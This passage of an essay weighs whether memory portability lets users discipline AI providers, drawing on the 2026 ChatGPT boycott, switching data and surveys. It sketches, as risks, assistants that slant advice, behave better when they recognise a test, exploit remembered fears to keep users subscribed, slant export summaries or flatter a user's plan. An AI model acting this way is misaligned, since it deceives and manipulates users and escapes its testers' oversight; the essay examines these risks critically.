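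Riley himself wrote in August 2025 that no significant lock-in was keeping users from switching. If half of the people who want to leave would do so anyway, and portability raised that share to 60%, departures would increase only from 2.5% to 3%. Portability would then be mainly a precaution against future lock-in. But only about 2.9% of American consumers pay for a major AI service, and the card data don't measure how attached everyone else is.

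### Bad companies and bad models

Whether users can act on a problem depends a great deal on whether it lies with the company or with its model.

| | Company misconduct | Model misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Selling advertising based on private profiles | Deceiving users or slanting advice |
| How users might find out | News reports, lawsuits, published terms | Their own experience, outside tests |
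| Where they could go | A company with better policies | A model without the same fault |
| What could spoil the export | The company withholds data | The model has distorted its notes |
| How the provider could respond | Change the policy | Retrain the model, if it can find the fault |

Journalists and courts can expose a company's conduct, and a rival can promise to behave differently, but many users don't know about even the practices that companies disclose. In a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American users, more than 80% were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but roughly 60% didn't know whether their own assistant trained on those conversations (Zou, 2026, *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*).

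Zou also counted how many of five protective steps each person had taken, such as deleting their history or using temporary chats. People who knew the assistant's training policy had taken 0.34 more steps on average, twice the increase associated with one more point of concern on a five-point scale. People who care about privacy may look up the policy because they already intend to act, so knowing it may not have caused them to take more steps. But the result suggests that worry alone won't get many users to leave.

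A model's faults can be invisible to an individual user. Suppose two accounting programs are equally good, and an assistant recommends the one made by its developer's business partner 55% of the time. Someone who asks twenty such questions would hear that name 11 times on average instead of 10, and wouldn't notice. A tester who asked 10,000 times would notice, because a fair assistant would almost always recommend each program between about 49% and 51% of the time.

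The test works only if the model behaves the same way for testers as for everyone else. But models sometimes show signs of recognizing a test, and they could then behave better than usual. If professional testers have this problem, ordinary users can't be expected to do better on their own.

Portability rules might make it slightly easier to notice problems with a provider, as well as to leave, if enough users donate their exported data and the exports include the assistant's replies. Researchers have already used donated ChatGPT histories to study its memory, and they could also search such histories for slanted advice. The model wrote the replies in these histories during ordinary use, when there were fewer cues that could suggest a test.

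### When users turned against OpenAI

According to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), Anthropic lost its contract with the US Defense Department on February 27, 2026, after refusing to loosen its safeguards on military use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department the next day, and calls to cancel ChatGPT spread online. Conditions for leaving ChatGPT were unusually good, because users had a well-publicized grievance and an obvious alternative, and Anthropic was about to introduce its memory import tool.

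*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from the app-data company Sensor Tower. Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on Saturday as on Friday, and one-star reviews rose by 775% on Saturday. Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, and passed ChatGPT's for the first time on Monday.

The effect on ChatGPT's usage was much smaller. Its daily US users fell by 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but were only 2% below the previous week's level. Its mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. The campaign group QuitGPT counted more than 2.5 million supporters, but FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that this total combined people who had canceled subscriptions, pledged to stop using the app, or shared news of the boycott. Even if all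 of them had left, ChatGPT would have lost less than 0.3% of its weekly users.

Two different sets of card data show that Claude's growth lasted beyond one weekend. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports that the number of paying American Claude customers rose by about 75% between January and June. Kitson reports that it tripled between January and April. These figures are too far apart to give a reliable size for the increase.

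It is much harder to say how much of this growth came from the dispute:

- The New Consumer's *Focus on AI* (2026) finds that spending on Claude had turned upward around the end of 2025.
- RealityMine's *The consumer AI race is ChatGPT's to lose* divides Claude's growth into three phases. The first began on January 12 with Cowork, an agent for people who don't program. The second followed a Super Bowl advertisement that mocked ads in AI, and raised daily use by 11%. The dispute then raised Claude's daily reach by 34% in two weeks.
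- Anthropic also released Claude 4.6 in February, and new models attract customers without any scandal.
- ChatGPT was already losing ground. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* notes that its share of the US mobile market fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026.

New Claude users hadn't necessarily left ChatGPT, either. The University of Maryland's *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026) describes ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all growing at the same time.

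The import tool's effect is even harder to isolate. Anthropic introduced it in March, so it can't have caused the first jump in Claude's downloads, which happened in February. It may have helped some newcomers stay, but none of these figures separates people who imported a memory from people who started fresh. Built In's *Why Are Millions of Users Leaving ChatGPT for Claude?* calls portability a core reason for the switching and says users could bring their chat histories without losing accumulated memory. It offers no measurements to support this, and it overstates what the tool does, since Claude accepts only a pasted summary.

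The departures didn't end OpenAI's military work. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article that draws on the BBC, reports that by October members of the armed forces were using OpenAI's tools more. The boycott may have influenced OpenAI in ways that don't show up in user numbers, for example by worrying its investors or staff. But a provider that loses 2% of its daily users for a week can easily decide that a government contract is worth the loss.

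### Attachment that no file can move

Some users want to keep the model itself. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, some users campaigned under the name Keep4o to get it back. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted the movement's posts by theme. Users described what they valued in GPT-4o, looked for alternatives, and complained of reduced capabilities and more rigid behavior. Another 5,566 posts, almost 10% of the total, were about users' rights and AI governance, including how much power a provider should have to change a model that people rely on.

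These users still had their accounts, and ChatGPT's next model could draw on the same saved memories. If memory were all that mattered to them, they would have had little reason to protest. They missed the model's manner, which comes mostly from its weights, and no export includes the weights. The posts come from committed campaigners, so they don't show how common such feelings are.

Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, offer a theory of how this dependence develops. An assistant can recall and combine everything in a shared history, while the user forgets most of it. She starts to rely on the assistant to remember what she decided and what usually works for her, and may come to feel that she can't manage alone. Leaving then becomes psychologically as well as practically harder. Dorri and Zwick expect portability rights to weaken this lock-in, but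 while a good export would give back the record of her decisions, it wouldn't restore her confidence in making them. The paper proposes these effects for others to test and has no data of its own.

A provider could also use its superior memory to talk people out of leaving. If the translator asked ChatGPT how to cancel, it could remind her of an error it caught that might have cost her a client. The reminder would be accurate, but it would omit the errors ChatGPT missed and play on a fear ChatGPT had inferred. A company might deliberately train a model to do this. A model could also learn to do it even if nobody intended it, if training rewarded whatever kept people subscribed.

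People may also trust the model but distrust its owner. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) reports that one user of an AI companion had more privacy concerns about the company than about the technology. Portable memory is a poor remedy for someone who wants to keep the companion but leave the company. That would require the company to release the model's weights for others to run.

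### An assistant that writes its own reference

Users who paste a summary into a new assistant rely on the old one to write it, which gives a provider that wants to keep them an opportunity to slant it. Dorri and Zwick use the term "narrative control" for the power that comes from holding the only complete record of a relationship. They discuss disputes and everyday summaries, not exports, and no experiment appears to have tested whether assistants slant the summaries they write for departing users.

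ChatGPT could leave out the translator's most useful terms so that Claude would perform badly and she would come back. It could also omit her complaints about its mistakes, or describe her as someone who needs constant reassurance, which would shape how Claude treated her. None of this would require an outright lie, and it would be hard to prove, because honest summaries also leave things out and a slanted summary can look just like a careless one.

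Her best protection is the full chat history. She can have a different company's model summarize it, then compare the result with the old assistant's summary. If complaints about mistranslated clauses appear in 40 chats but not in the old summary, she has good reason to discard that summary and use the new one. The comparison shows what is missing but not why. It also requires giving her chats to another company, so she may prefer to do it with the provider she is moving to.

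### Beliefs that move with the user

A complete and accurate history can still carry the old assistant's influence. For example, a man plans to put his savings into a restaurant, and in March his assistant calls the idea brilliant. By May, after many similar conversations, he writes, "My plan is solid, I just need funding." A new assistant that reads his history could reasonably note that he has a solid plan, because he said so.

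Using only the user's own messages protects against an old model's distorted notes, but here it would make things worse by removing the March conversation, which shows where his confidence came from. The new assistant needs the old replies as evidence but should treat them as claims to check. It could then record that he believes his plan is sound, that another assistant encouraged this belief, and that nobody has examined the budget.

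He could also leave these conversations behind and describe the restaurant to the new assistant from scratch. Slachmuijlder argues that companies should let people choose to be remembered less or forgotten entirely, because some users are safest when an assistant remembers nothing. She gives the example of an agent for young peacebuilders that keeps nothing after a session ends. Such an agent can't lock anyone in, but its users miss out on the benefits of memory.

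### When leaving doesn't help

Users who leave may find the same fault elsewhere. Slachmuijlder cites a test by Tech Against Terrorism in which three in five of more than 130 models failed on counterterrorism safety. Better choices existed, but a user choosing at random was more likely to pick a model that failed. The 2026 boycott had a similar problem. A protester interviewed in Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* had moved to Gemini because OpenAI's willingness to go along with the government scared her. By June, the Defense Department was testing Google's models, along with OpenAI's and xAI's, as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

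Gemini may have gained more than Claude from changes in users' preferences. In a YouGov survey reported in EMARKETER's *Consumers' preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT's lead*, the share of AI users who preferred ChatGPT fell 5.9 percentage points between February and July 2026, while Gemini's share rose 6.8 points. The survey doesn't show why preferences changed, but it gives little reason to think most people chose based on military policy.

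Portability also makes it easier to leave a good provider for a worse one. Users may do this because they notice criticism immediately, while flattery can feel like good service. Suppose an honest assistant tells people when their work is weak. Half of its users notice that it is less encouraging than they would like, and half of those know a friendlier alternative. If 20% of this last group switch without portability and 60% switch with it, the honest provider's losses grow from 5% to 15% of its users. The provider with the hard-to-spot problem in the earlier example loses only 3%.

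One reply is that any competitive market has this weakness, and that locking people into the assistant they chose first is a poor way to protect them. Users also value some kinds of honesty. In Zou's survey, their choices between hypothetical plans implied that avoiding sponsored answers was worth $6.46 a month to them. This shows that they dislike advertising, but it doesn't show that they would stay with an assistant that criticized their business plan.

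Users may also have no selfish reason to leave when an assistant harms other people. An agent that floods strangers with sales messages may suit its owner very well. The boycott shows that some people will leave anyway, since they left over surveillance and weapons rather than anything ChatGPT had done to them. But that issue was in the news for days, and an agent's routine harm to strangers would rarely get such attention, so preventing it has to depend mostly on laws and liability.

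### Large buyers, ratings and second assistants

Businesses and governments can put more pressure on a provider by leaving than individuals can, because one decision can move thousands of users. Fortune's *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (2026), for instance, reports that JPMorgan blocked its Hong Kong staff from using Claude. Large organizations can also employ people to test a model. They can negotiate a right to full exports and advance notice of model changes, which no individual subscriber could.

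The clearest example of a large buyer leaving a provider is the Defense Department, which left Anthropic because the company kept its safeguards. If other customers did the same, the threat of losing them would push companies to be less cautious. Providers respond to the customers who might leave, and those customers' interests may not match the public's.

Leaving was also slow for such a determined and powerful customer. The department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February and planned to remove its products by the end of August. In September it was still preparing to move its classified work, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The department stopped using Claude about two months late because several of its systems relied on Claude, including Maven, a data platform run by Palantir, and a portable memory file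 would have done little to reduce that dependence.

Software developers often put off changing models too. *When the Model Retires* (2026) looked at open-source applications whose AI models were being withdrawn, and classed 89% of the changes away from Anthropic's retired models as reactive, or made after the fact. The figures for OpenAI and Google were 66% and 64%. Businesses may do better, since many hobby projects have nobody watching for announcements. But if technical users often wait until a model is gone, they are unlikely to leave promptly over a subtle fault. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) also found that most firms concentrate their use on one model, even though a growing number were trying several.

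Independent ratings can help users notice a problem and find a better alternative, which portability doesn't do. Slachmuijlder mentions KORA, which ranks models on child safety, and ImpactBench, which tests how they affect well-being. In the invented example, ratings that raised the share of users who notice a problem from 10% to 40% helped slightly more than portability, and the two together helped far more than either alone. Ratings only work if they reach people who don't follow AI and if the testers don't depend on the companies they rate. They also need evidence from ordinary use, since models may recognize a test.

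People who use two assistants can make some of these comparisons themselves. Someone who asks both which accounting program to buy may notice a slant that neither answer would reveal alone, unless both have the same slant. They would also lose less by leaving either assistant, since the other already knows something about them. Zou found that 43% of users rely on different assistants for different tasks. Using an assistant also seems to increase trust in it. Among people who knew of Claude but didn't use it, 41% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users, though people who already trusted it may have been more likely to try it.

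People who pay for two assistants seem more likely to drop one. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025. Six months later, 72.5% of those who had also paid for Claude were still paying for ChatGPT, compared with 80.4% of the others. Of the people who had paid for both, 24.7% kept only Claude and 5.0% kept only ChatGPT. Having two subscriptions didn't necessarily cause people to leave ChatGPT, since they may have been losing interest in it when they signed up for Claude.

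Egan and colleagues find, however, that paying for several AI services has become less common as each service has become more capable. If that continues, fewer people will have a second assistant that already has information about them, and more of those who want to leave a provider will depend on portable memory.
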